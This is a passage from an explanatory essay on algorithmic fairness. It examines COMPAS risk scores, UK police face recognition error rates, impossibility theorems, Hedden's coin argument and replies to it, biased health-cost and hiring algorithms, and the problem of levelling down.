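One such fault is scarce data on one group. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs often misjudged the gender of dark-skinned people, especially women. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a shortage of dark-skinned faces in popular datasets may be the reason. They also mention that courts across the United States used a risk tool built from the records of 452 defendants in Ohio. More data can reduce these errors, but it would not remove a gap that comes from different base rates.

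The same fact can also predict less well, or predict something different, in one group than in another. The clearest example in Broward County concerns sex. Among defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, but more than 60% of the men did. Race can matter similarly. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black drug seller than a white one, the Black seller will have more past arrests than a white seller who has made the same number of sales, and a model that treats every arrest alike will overestimate the Black seller's risk.

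Developers can often correct this by letting the model use group membership, as Wisconsin does with separate risk tools for men and women. The model could then learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. The correction works only if the outcome itself is recorded accurately, and a model that uses race may be illegal.

Errors in the recorded outcome are harder to deal with. Suppose that 300 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and that the police catch 240 of them in the first group and 150 in the second. The recorded base rates are 24% and 15%, although the true rate in both groups is 30%. A tool that learns from these records will rate the first group as riskier. A tester who uses the same records may find the scores perfectly calibrated, and will count flagged reoffenders whom the police never caught as false positives.

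Bias in arrest data is more serious for some crimes than for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' reports, and other research finding that Black and Hispanic drug offenders were more likely to be arrested than white ones. Their own figures on violence are therefore more trustworthy than figures on any new misdemeanor or felony, which the main COMPAS score was meant to predict.

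Medical records have a similar weakness. If people in one group see doctors less often, more of their illnesses go undiagnosed, and a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate how sick they are and miss people who are ill. The hospital may not notice these errors, because its records list those people as healthy, so the predictions look correct.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition is easier to test than predictions of crime or illness. The tester knows who is in each photograph, so biased arrest records cannot distort the results, and different rates of offending cannot explain a gap in error rates.

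A one-to-one face recognition system compares two photographs to check that they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone, while a one-to-many system searches a database for a face. NIST, whose 2019 study of racial differences used 18.27 million images, pointed out that a false negative on a phone may only mean that the owner has to try again, whereas a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

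NIST still tests companies' algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics* page summarises how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking of the best one-to-one algorithms changed in the September 2026 update, but differences between demographic groups persisted.

The most detailed recent figures come from Britain, where police forces use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested that algorithm on photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, for *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a report that the Home Office commissioned and published in December 2025. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of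 Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the second kind of search, any match is a false positive. The system reports a match only if the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold, and the results depended heavily on where the laboratory set it.

| Threshold | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women | Correct matches found, everyone |
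|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, false positives were more than a hundred times as common for Black people as for white people. That ratio is very uncertain because there were hardly any errors for white people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap came almost entirely from Black women, as the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%.

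At a threshold of 0.9, the system produced no false positives, but it found the correct match for 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A tester who looked only at false positives would have missed this difference.

A false positive here harms someone in the database rather than the person in the photograph. The person in the database may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Most false matches have the same ethnicity and sex as the person the police are looking for, so the burden on each group also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, the laboratory estimated that Black women would be 37% of the top false matches and white men 4% if the police searched for all groups equally often. If searches were proportional to arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. But Black women made up about 1% of those arrests and white men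 69%, so Black women would still appear far more often than the searches alone could explain.

These rates may not hold in real investigations. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but the police often have only a still from a security camera. The real database is also a hundred times larger.

The government's accompanying *Summary* (2025) doesn't give the threshold the police use, but reports that their operational setting finds the correct match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, that happened only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the racial gap was large. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully pressed to keep using the system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A setting that protects people in the database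 from false matches also misses some true ones, and the forces preferred longer lists of potential suspects.

A better algorithm may avoid much of this trade-off. The laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that this algorithm found every correct match and showed "no significant demographic variation in performance". This fits the exception in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, since error rates near zero cannot differ much between groups. Predictions of reoffending are unlikely to be that accurate, because they concern something that has not happened yet.

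The *Summary* stresses that British police treat a match only as a lead, which a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that this did not always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

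The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, as of March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

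## Whether a fair system must be free of bias

If bias means wrongful bias, a fair system must be free of it by definition. But it may still be right to use a wrongfully biased system. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) discusses the view that it is wrong, other things being equal, to judge people by statistics about others like them. Sarah Moss, who defends this view, still thinks an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if doing so makes the patient more likely to survive. The wrong would remain in that case, but the benefit would outweigh it.

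The claim that a fair system must be free of statistical bias is hard to defend, since a lender may reasonably accept a slightly biased estimate to make smaller mistakes. Philosophers have mostly argued about group disparity.

### A dilemma about group disparities

Suppose someone holds that a fair system must have no group disparities at all. The impossibility theorem then leads to an awkward conclusion:

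1. A fair system has no group disparity in any of the rates that parity measures compare.
2. If base rates differ between groups, a system that makes mistakes cannot equalise all of these rates.
3. Base rates nearly always differ, and real systems make mistakes.
4. Therefore, no realistic system is fair.

The second premise is a mathematical result and the third is hard to dispute, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the first premise and accept that fairness does not require all of the parities.

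Some scholars seem willing to accept the conclusion. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson: "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." But the first premise sets a standard that even a perfect predictor would fail. If the lender in the earlier example knew for certain who would repay, it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates demographic parity. Yet it would never refuse a borrower who would repay, so it is hard to see who could complain about its predictions.

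Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, read the theorem less pessimistically. A lender controls its own predictions but not the circumstances that gave the groups different base rates. The theorem shows that the lender cannot end every disparity by changing those predictions. This limit reflects existing inequality and does not settle whether the lender has acted unfairly.

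The dilemma does not settle which parities to give up, though. For that we need an argument about particular measures.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden looked for an algorithm so obviously fair that any measure it violated could not be necessary for fairness. He was concerned with unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to, which is what parity measures are supposed to detect.

In his example, everyone gets a weighted coin at random, and each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A random process then sends each person to room A or room B. The algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the chance on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

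Suppose the rooms fill up as follows, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| Room | Label | People | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Ten people in room A have coins that land tails, and the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for three of them, a false positive rate of 30%. In room B, the rate is four out of ten, or 40%. Hedden lists eleven criteria that researchers have proposed as necessary for fairness, and the algorithm violates ten of them.

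| What should be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct (precision) | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
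| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The only criterion it meets is calibration within groups, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room.

The gaps exist because room A has mostly clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel described this problem as infra-marginality. Unequal base rates don't explain the gaps, because half the coins in each room land heads. The algorithm could meet all eleven criteria by giving everyone a score of 0.5 and predicting heads for everyone, but it would then get 20 of the 40 predictions wrong instead of 12.

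Hedden's argument has three premises: the coin algorithm is fair, it violates the ten criteria, and a criterion that a fair algorithm can violate is not necessary for fairness. It follows that none of the ten is necessary.

Hedden admits that rooms are not much like races. Nobody has been oppressed because of their room, and the room has no effect on the coin. Real groups with equal base rates would probably also have more similar spreads of risk than these two rooms. But one counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough to refute a claim about every fair algorithm.

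He also gives a version without coins, which works with any perfectly calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts who will default on a loan. The borrowers are sent to two rooms at random. Depending on who ends up in which room, the algorithm may violate the same ten criteria. Some borrowers may have become poor through injustice, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

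### Predictions based on other people

Viganò and colleagues accept that the coin algorithm is fair and that the ten criteria are therefore not necessary for every kind of prediction, but they deny that this conclusion applies to tools like COMPAS. Someone could check a coin's label by tossing that coin a thousand times, but nobody can repeatedly release the same defendant under the same conditions to see how often they reoffend. The developers of COMPAS therefore had to rely on what other defendants did.

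Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. One insurer might set a driver's premium using only that driver's accidents, while another uses the accidents of other people of the same age and gender. The second insurer makes a careful driver pay for how strangers drive. If people have a right to be treated as individuals, predictions based on other people's data go against that right and need a justification. The benefits of accurate prediction might justify them, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equal false positive and false negative rates might be what makes it proportionate. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, only that the coin example gives no reason to rule it out.

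Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies with a different coin example. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same weighting, and the labels come from tossing other coins in the batch. Society then uses the coins to distribute a scarce good that it wants to allocate by lottery. The labels now depend on data about a group, but the algorithm still seems fair. Viganò and colleagues could answer that coins have no right to be treated as individuals.

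Hedden's loan example is harder for them to answer, because those scores can come from other borrowers' records. Borrowers in both rooms may have the same objection to that, and a difference in error rates between the rooms does not seem to strengthen it.

### Base rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a twelfth criterion, called base rate tracking. It requires that the average risk score minus the base rate be the same for every group. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the criterion is meant to ensure an algorithm treats groups differently only as far as they differ in the trait it predicts.

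The coin algorithm meets this criterion, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. Eva can therefore accept all three of Hedden's premises, but he denies the further suggestion that calibration is the only statistical criterion not ruled out.

Calibrated scores always satisfy base rate tracking, because a group's average score then equals its base rate. But scores can track base rates without being calibrated. If the lender added 0.1 to every calibrated score in both groups, the scores would no longer be calibrated, but they would still track base rates. If it added 0.1 only in group A, they would no longer track base rates either.

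One might hope that replacing calibration with this weaker requirement would avoid the impossibility theorem. Stewart and colleagues proved that it does not. Call a group's base rate p, the average score of people without the trait x, and the average score of people with it y. The average score minus the base rate is then

(1 − p) × x + p × y − p = x − p × (x + 1 − y)

Base rate tracking requires this to be equal across groups. If x and y are also equal across groups, as balanced errors require, then p × (x + 1 − y) must be equal too. That is possible only if the base rates are the same or x + 1 − y is zero. In the second case, x is 0 and y is 1, so prediction is perfect.

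Fleisher argues that neither calibration nor base rate tracking is necessary for fairness. He imagines a city that must decide which houses to check and treat for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have it, but treatment is cheap and missing a case could poison a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners with that score have a higher risk than white homeowners with the same score, and the average scores are equal although the base rates are not. The system therefore violates both criteria, yet nobody has reason to complain. A defender of calibration could reply that a score of 10 here is a recommendation to treat the house, not an estimate of risk, and that calibration applies only to estimates.

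### Fair predictions and fair allocations

A third way to resist Hedden is to accept his conclusion about predictions but deny that it settles anything about decisions. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) divides algorithmic decision-making into these two stages. Predictions can be unfair because they contain systematic errors about one group. Beigang thinks a different solution is needed when decisions are unfair because they distribute some good unjustly.

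If people lost a job whenever the algorithm predicted heads for them, and only those whose coins landed heads were unsuited to it, suitable people in room B would lose the job more often than suitable people in room A. Hedden considers adding payoffs to his example and thinks the algorithm would still be fair, because a person's room doesn't affect how it treats them. But he agrees that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Whether the distribution of jobs should satisfy some parity measure is a question about distributive justice, and a theory of justice could require it to.

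Even when predictions are assessed separately from the decisions based on them, they must be more than accurate. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictive models must also meet their own standards of justice, however they are used.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Hedden's argument covers many criteria. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, focuses on the false positive rate, the measure ProPublica used to criticize COMPAS, and argues that it has nothing directly to do with fairness.

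He imagines a teacher who marks 30 papers from each of two classes. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, but the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Precision of a B | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

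Filbert, a student in class 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A papers in his class were four times as likely to get a B as A papers in class 1. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his class. The teacher used the same standards for both classes, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in class 1. Long adds that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfairness based on the difference, and that without such a complaint there is no unfairness.

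Long also objects to what equal false positive rates would require. The teacher would have to raise grades in class 2 or lower them in class 1 just because the classes contain different numbers of good papers. In another of his examples, a government gives cash to defendants who are likely to be rearrested. Black defendants have the higher base rate, so equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them. Some would then lose the money while white defendants with the same risk kept it.

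The weak point in Long's argument is the claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer class 1. Suppose the teacher misreads one paper in five, regardless of quality or class. Class 1 would then get 12 Bs, 8 of them correct, and class 2 would get 18 Bs, 16 of them correct. The false positive rate would be 20% in both classes, but precision would differ, at 67% and 89%. So in Long's example something must make A papers in class 2 easier to mistake for Bs.

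Perhaps those papers were closer to the borderline. In that case Long is right, because Filbert's paper would have got a B in either class. But perhaps the teacher knew that class 2 was weaker and gave its doubtful papers a B. The same paper might then have got an A in class 1, and Filbert would have good reason to wish he had been there. Long rules this out by stipulating that the grading procedure is the same for both classes. Someone who sees only a real system's error rates cannot rule it out, even if precision is equal across groups. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a reason to look for unfairness, but not proof of it.

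The teacher who misreads one paper in five also raises a problem for calibration. The teacher treats every paper alike, but a B is better evidence of a weak paper in class 2 than in class 1. To make a B mean the same in both, the teacher would have to consider the student's class. Hedden recognises a similar conflict. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that the chance of heads was 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, only an algorithm that used people's rooms could be calibrated. He would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership than give up calibration.

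Many people would disagree with him about hiring. An employer who marks down applicants because others from their group did badly may make better-calibrated predictions, but the practice looks like clear discrimination. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that our view of algorithms should match our view of discrimination in ordinary job markets.

Long thinks that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If courts detain a large share of the harmless people in one community, each further detention may do more damage there. Detention may also be worse for Black defendants for other reasons. Either would justify a higher threshold for detaining them, but the justification would be the greater harm of mistaken detentions rather than the unequal rates themselves.

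### Unequal treatment to correct an injustice

Most of the disparities discussed so far were unintended, but a developer might also create one on purpose to make up for an injustice. Fleisher describes a college admissions system that scores applicants on their chance of graduating but gives Black applicants higher scores than their chances alone would justify. A score of 7 then means a lower chance of graduating for a Black applicant than for a white one, so the scores are not calibrated. Fleisher, who thinks affirmative action can be fair, considers this system fair.

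Whether a fair system must be free of bias depends partly on how we reason about justice in an unjust world. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from particular injustices and try to work out what causes them and who should correct them. If a just society would ignore race, ideal theory can seem to imply that colleges should ignore it now. Fazelpour and Lipton object that ignoring race now would block attempts to repair the damage done by past racial discrimination.

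They think most technical work on fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose a parity they would expect in a fair world, measure how far a system is from it, and adjust the algorithm to close the gap. But similar gaps can have very different causes. In American higher education, Black and East Asian students are represented at different rates from white students. The gap between Black and white students comes from a history of discrimination, while the gap that appears to favour Asian students exists despite discrimination against them. A developer who treats both gaps as violations of demographic parity will miss this difference.

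A correction that ignores causes can also harm the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe methods that hide gender from an algorithm but force it to admit men and women at equal rates. In a test on admissions data for a graduate program in computer science, one such method equalised the rates by favouring applicants with traits statistically more common among women, such as choosing human-computer interaction as a subfield. This put women who applied in fields with few women, such as machine learning, at a disadvantage.

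People who want to correct an injustice can disagree about where to do it. Zhang (2022) argues that if what matters is relational equality, the ideal of people relating to one another as equals, then courts that use pretrial risk scores should lower them for Black defendants. Hedden would generally rather leave a fair prediction alone and intervene elsewhere, for example by using different thresholds or changing the tax system. He compares this to charging drivers to enter a crowded city. If the charge is hard on poor people, it may be better to cut their taxes than to complicate the charge. But he accepts that governments may refuse to make such changes and that developers usually cannot make them do so. In some such cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify an algorithm that is itself fair.

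If Fleisher's admissions system is fair, it is a counterexample to the claim that a fair system must have calibrated scores, but not to the claim that a fair system must be free of wrongful bias, because a justified correction is not wrongful.

### What remains of the claim

Some practitioners say that nobody can remove all bias from an AI system. They are right if they mean group disparities, but weaker versions of the claim that a fair system must be free of bias do not require removing every disparity.

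On one view, a fair system has no unjustified disparities. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a precise version of this view for decisions based on predictions. They argue that people who are equal in the features that justify different outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm.

How much this principle demands depends on which features justify a decision. Suppose a loan is justified if the borrower would in fact repay it. Reliable borrowers in both groups should then have the same chance of a loan, and the lender fails because it refuses 15% of them in group A and 3.75% in group B. If a loan is instead justified by the risk the lender can estimate when it decides, people with the same score should get the same decision, and the lender passes. The principle does not determine which answer is right, but it does require a developer to choose one and defend it. The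 developer must then compare people who are alike in the chosen feature and either justify or remove any remaining difference in how they are treated.

Fleisher weakens the requirement differently, treating a disparity as evidence of unfairness that further facts can outweigh or explain away. A gap in false positive rates is worrying when a false positive means jail. It is much less worrying in an example he takes from the philosopher Clinton Castro, where defendants judged to be at high risk of violence get free anger management counselling. Men would have the higher false positive rate, but this would only mean that harmless men are offered counselling more often than harmless women.

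On this account, a developer should work out what results to expect from a fair system in its setting, and investigate if the actual results differ. For a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan, Fleisher would expect calibration. If base rates differ, he would then also expect unequal false positive rates, so these would not be a sign of unfairness.

If the investigation finds something wrong, the developer has to fix the cause, not just the measurement. A developer could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but this would send more harmless white people to jail without helping any Black defendant.

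## How a system can pass a bias test and still be unfair

A single system that is unbiased but unfair would show that freedom from bias is not sufficient for fairness. But people usually call a system unbiased because it passed a particular test. If a broader test of bias would have caught the problem, the case shows only that the first test was too narrow.

### The wrong target

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, they apply these algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Expected cost seems a reasonable guide to how much care a patient needs.

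According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of health data, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A tester who compared its predictions with patients' bills would have found nothing wrong.

Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five each cost $8,000 a year, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately gives them the same score. If the program admits anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, a white patient needs five illnesses to qualify and a Black patient needs six.

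Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of almost 50,000 patients, 6,079 of them Black. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white ones. They estimated that if patients with the same score were equally sick, Black patients' share of those selected for extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

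The manufacturer found the same bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the number of chronic conditions a patient was likely to have. By one measure, this reduced the bias by more than 80%.

The original algorithm was unfair because it passed over sicker patients in favour of healthier ones for a program meant for people with great health needs. It passed a bias test only because the test checked its scores against cost, the same wrong target the algorithm used. The scores were still biased as a measure of need.

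A broader bias test can include this problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls it label bias and includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But this requires a judgement about what the program is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit should therefore identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. An auditor who takes the objective as given may certify an unequal policy.

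### Hiring tools that pass a pooled audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45 / 60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

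The ratio depends on which applications the auditor counts together. Suppose that one company's tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

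The tool passes the bias test when the auditor pools the two jobs, but fails when the auditor tests the finance job alone. A high pass rate for Black applicants for warehouse work doesn't help a Black applicant for the finance job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, found that pooling hides disparities. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from people chosen at random from its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at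 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a pooled analysis with a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position separately, leaving out positions where too few applicants had reported their race. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could check. Those positions received almost 40,000 applications from Black people, 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended both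 groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed.

The 26% is a share of applications from Black applicants, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes it as a share of the applicants themselves. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 31%.

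The problem was more common in some kinds of work than in others.

| Type of work | Overall impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions checked | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |

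Every overall ratio in this table is above 0.8, so even a separate audit of each type of work would have missed the failures within that type.

The disparities did not offset each other as closely as in the warehouse and finance example. White applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. The pooled ratio looks acceptable largely because the gaps in most other positions were smaller.

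New York's rules may allow the same mistake. The official guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read its worked example as merging all of that data. They also note that employers can decide whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect.

The cause of the disparities is unclear. The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model. In Smith's interview *Q&A* (2026), the economist Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race and that the employers' existing staff probably weren't very diverse. But she stresses that the study has no causal evidence. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request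 for comment.

The researchers also had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, and about 60% of applicants had not reported their race. The results are a good reason to investigate particular positions, but they do not prove that the models were wrongfully biased. If the models were wrongfully biased, a finer bias test would be enough to detect it.

The study also found that 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, a problem that no comparison between racial groups would reveal. If every model had rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, and the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Part of the reason for the gap is that pymetrics reused people's results for applications within the next 330 days, so someone who applied to four positions in that period was judged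 on the same set of games each time.

Such repeated rejection isn't necessarily unfair, since some people may have been poorly suited to every job they applied for. But if the games scored others inaccurately, the same error could have shut them out of several companies. These people would have a serious complaint even if they made up the same share of every racial group.

### People and institutions around the algorithm

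The hiring study covers only the first stage of selection, because the researchers could not see what hiring managers did with the recommendations. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe argue in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that we cannot judge the fairness of a decision from the algorithm alone. They reviewed 310 articles and found that most treated unfairness as either a technical fault or a product of society, and few looked at how the two interact.

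In their view, a decision system has a technical part, such as software and data, and a social part, such as the people who use it and the rules they follow. In a court that uses risk scores, for example, the social part includes judges, lawyers, prison staff and defendants. People change how they work in response to the algorithm, and developers retrain it on people's decisions, so a fairer algorithm does not guarantee a fairer system.

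Suppose a lender's classifier wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 reliable borrowers in each of two groups, so it passes a test for equal false positive rates. Loan officers then review every flag and overturn 40 of the mistakes in the first group but only 10 in the second, perhaps because they find applicants from the first group easier to believe. The lender ends up denying loans to 60 reliable borrowers in the first group and 90 in the second.

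Companies often present a human reviewer as a safeguard against unfair algorithms. Dolata and colleagues doubt that reviewers are independent enough for this. The algorithm may direct their attention to some facts and away from others, and they may look for ways to justify its output instead of checking it.

They also criticise researchers for reducing fairness to how evenly a system distributes something across groups. If face recognition fails for some people of colour, a researcher may count this as an uneven distribution of correct matches, but the failure is also an affront to those people's dignity. A comparison between groups can also overlook changes over time. Someone who behaves as before may get a worse decision because other people's behaviour has changed and the system has adapted to it.

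This argument strongly supports testing whole decisions. It gives weaker support to the claim that freedom from bias is not sufficient for fairness, because Dolata and colleagues still describe much of the unfairness in the wider system as bias or discrimination. In the lending example, an auditor who compared final refusals would find the disparity that the loan officers created.

### Equal errors at a worse level

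Suppose that a system for detecting lung cancer misses 5% of cases among white patients and 15% among Black patients, and a bias test requires equal false negative rates. The developers could try to lower the rate for Black patients to 5%, but they could also pass the test by letting the rate for white patients rise to 15%. If each group includes 1,000 people with cancer, the system would then miss 300 cases instead of 200. The additional 100 missed cases would all be among white patients, and no Black patient would be better off.

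Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from moral philosophy. They also use cancer screening to explain how well-meaning developers could end up doing it. The developers first take Black patients whom the system rated low-risk without much confidence, and change some of those ratings to high-risk. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, which is worthwhile because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. Eventually there are too many false alarms to justify going further. If a gap remains, the developers can close it only by changing some white patients' ratings from high-risk to low-risk.

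Few developers would do that by hand, but software can do it for them. Developers commonly look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a chosen parity measure. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the software tends to improve results for one group and worsen them for the other until the results match.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Those examples were milder than the cancer case with 15% errors for everyone, because the worse-off group did gain something. But the paper also cites computer vision research in which most fairness methods reduced the gap by making the system miss more cases in every group.

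Developers may not notice the damage, because they usually report only the difference between groups. That difference is zero whether the system misses 5% of cancers in both groups or 15% in both.

Someone who values only equality would have no reason to prefer the first system to the second, but few philosophers hold such a strict view. Equal error rates address the complaint that a system treats one group worse than another, but people can still object that it treats them worse than they deserve.

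The same issue arises in law. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure, partly because the city had no duty to provide pools. Black and white residents now had equal access because nobody could use a public pool, but Black residents had gained nothing and had good reason to feel insulted.

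Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. Benton County, Oregon, for example, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's marriage law was in dispute. Gay and lesbian residents supported this because it was temporary and put pressure on the state to let them marry. It is hard to think of a similar justification for missing more cancers.

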